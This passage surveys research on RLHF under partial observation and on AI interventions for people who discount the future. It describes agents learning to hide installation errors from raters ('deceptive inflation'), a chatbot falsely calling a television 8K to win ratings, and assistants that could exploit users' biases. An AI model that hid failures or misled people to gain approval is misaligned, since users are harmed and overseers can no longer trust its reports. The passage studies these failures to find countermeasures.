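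At each step, the AI can temporarily raise the patient's discount factor, for example by guiding them through an exercise in imagining future events as if they were happening now. It can also make the session more rewarding, perhaps with a badge, or do nothing. Interventions have a downside, so the AI should intervene only when doing so is likely to change what the patient does.

Suppose recovery is worth 10, each session feels like −1, every session brings the patient one step closer, and quitting is worth 0. With n sessions left, carrying on is worth

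10γⁿ − (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

The table shows this value for a patient whose discount factor is normally 0.5 but rises to 0.8 when the AI intervenes:

| Sessions left | Value with γ = 0.5 | Value with γ = 0.8 | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | None, the patient still skips |
| 4 | −1.3 | 1.1 | The patient exercises |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.7 | The patient exercises |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | None, the patient exercises anyway |
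| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | None, the patient exercises anyway |

Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for the AI always has this form, although any of the three stages may be missing. They also prove that the AI loses nothing by using this simple model for a more complicated person, as long as the best plan for that person has the same form.

The simple model also lets the AI learn quickly. In simulations with 200 sampled patients, the AI reached near-ideal performance in fewer episodes than any other method tested, while a general-purpose learning method needed hundreds of episodes to do better than random interventions. Small errors in the model's assumptions usually had little effect, but performance was sensitive to errors about how far the patient was from the goal.

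The researchers didn't test people with a strict planning horizon. Someone who looks only three steps ahead would still ignore a reward five steps away if their discount factor were raised.

When Nofshin (2025) wrote *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, a study with language learners was still under way, so there was not yet evidence that this system improves real people's behaviour. Nofshin also describes a follow-up simulation of people who discounted hyperbolically. Exact hyperbolic planning takes too much computation, so one AI used an approximation. It learned worse interventions than an AI that wrongly assumed a constant discount factor. A more realistic human model can therefore be less useful if the AI can't plan with it accurately.

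### Raters who see only part of what happened

Standard RLHF methods assume raters see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when raters see only part of what is relevant, such as a log of the commands an AI agent ran.

Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user finds out too late. On average, installing normally is worth 1 and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.

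The rater sees only the log. If the program doesn't appear in the log, either the agent never tried to install it, which is worth 0, or it hid a failure. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values such a log at −0.6. Hiding errors then earns an average rating of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, compared with 1 for installing normally, so the agent learns to hide errors in training. It would learn to install normally only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds.

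Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the truly best policy, the agent's policy looks better to the rater and makes the rater overestimate the results more. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

A suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose an installation always succeeds and is worth 6, but leaves no message in the log. The agent can print a long report to prove that it worked, but having to read the report lowers the value to the user to 4. A rater who thinks an installation without a message succeeds only half the time values it at 3, so training favours the report. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, where the agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work but does worse by the user's real standards.

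They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, training on partial views can go wrong only in these two ways. Any policy that is best according to the ratings but not in reality must show at least one of them, compared with a policy that is best in reality but not according to the ratings.

Developers who know what the rater believes after seeing each log could try to correct for the rater's limited view by treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater thinks happened. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it three times. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so even developers who know the rater's beliefs perfectly can't tell how much the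 rater values each case separately.

Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about what the rater values, provided that the ratings would identify those values uniquely if the beliefs were modeled correctly. Hong and colleagues' bound has a similar condition.

Nobody forms beliefs about every step a complicated system might have taken, so Lang and Forré's later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), assumes instead that raters think in terms of *features*, such as whether the program works. Raters add up the values of the features, weighting each by how strongly they believe it is present. In an experiment from 2017, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could credit the good rating to grasping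 the ball.

The ratings have to let the developer work out the value of each feature separately. If a rater gives 5 to every answer they believe is both correct and polite, the developer learns only that the two features are worth 5 together. If the rater also gives 3 to an answer they believe is correct but rude, then correctness is worth 3 and politeness 2.

Developers don't know which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a broader set of features, as long as it can represent everything the rater's features can and the ratings still determine a single answer. They suggest building such a set from the internal workings of a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

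### Showing raters the consequences

Raters also have to predict what will happen after an interaction, and an AI system can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who needs an 8K television. A chatbot falsely says that a particular television is 8K, and the shopper rates the chatbot highly before the television arrives.

Their method simulates what the customer does next and what happens as a result, then asks for a rating. For example, the simulation might show that the television isn't 8K after all. The simulation may be wrong, but its predictions about the product don't depend on the chatbot's answer, so the chatbot has no incentive to make the product sound better than it is.

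Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise on shopping, restaurants and courses, with a language model standing in for both customers and raters. The true score was −1 if a purchase didn't meet the customer's requirement and 0 if the customer bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8. In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the true score below zero. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both.

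The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement, asked one of the chatbots about products, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and chose whether to keep it. Finally, everyone rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
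|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one gave people much worse results. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can miss the harm from bad advice. It doesn't show that ratings from real people would train a better chatbot, because the training ratings came from a language model.

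The study also provides little evidence about short planning horizons. Shoppers made mistakes because they couldn't check the product's features and believed a false claim, which would also have misled someone with perfect foresight. For people who neglect later consequences, the simulation would have to run long enough to include those consequences.

### When help overrides what people want

Someone who skips a therapy session may have decided that recovery isn't worth the pain. Nofshin acknowledges that in a single setting, a person with a low discount factor can behave just like someone who cares little about the goal. Raising the discount factor would help the first person pursue their goal but push the second towards something they don't much want.

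Nofshin and colleagues reply that designers should use their system only for people who already have a long-term goal, and that the AI must not change that goal. This rules out choosing a goal for someone, but people can change their minds. A patient who signed up in January and skips sessions in March may be giving in to discomfort or may have dropped the goal, and the AI would need to ask which.

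Çelikok and colleagues, like De Peuter and Kaski, rely on the person's right to refuse. That safeguard weakens as refusing gets harder. In the donut example, the car's choice stood more often when overriding it was more difficult. Someone who doesn't take the wheel may still disagree with the route, so an assistant shouldn't count every accepted suggestion as approval. De Peuter and Kaski also warn that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

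Asking for ratings after the outcome leaves the judgement to the person, but designers still have to choose when to ask. Someone might rate a donut highly while eating it and poorly an hour later. The shopping study avoided this conflict by giving each participant a fixed requirement.

An assistant could also avoid deciding which of a person's wishes is the real one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI system should protect people's ability to reach many possible goals, without trying to infer which one they have. They measure a person's power as

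I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over every possible goal g

C(g) is the probability that the person would reach g if they wanted to, reduced for delay, and ζ > 1 gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of k goals they choose has a power of log₂ k.

The calculation accounts for people's planning limits. If we ignore delay, a person in the corridor with a three-step horizon can reach the snack but would never set out for the restaurant, so their power is log₂ 1 = 0. Moving the restaurant within three steps raises their power to log₂ 2 = 1. The assistant therefore has a reason to move the restaurant even if it doesn't know which meal the person prefers, and the person can still choose the snack.

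Heitzig and Potham's proposal is only theoretical so far, and it still requires an accurate human model. An assistant that assumed the person planned fully ahead would calculate that they could already reach both meals and leave the restaurant where it was.
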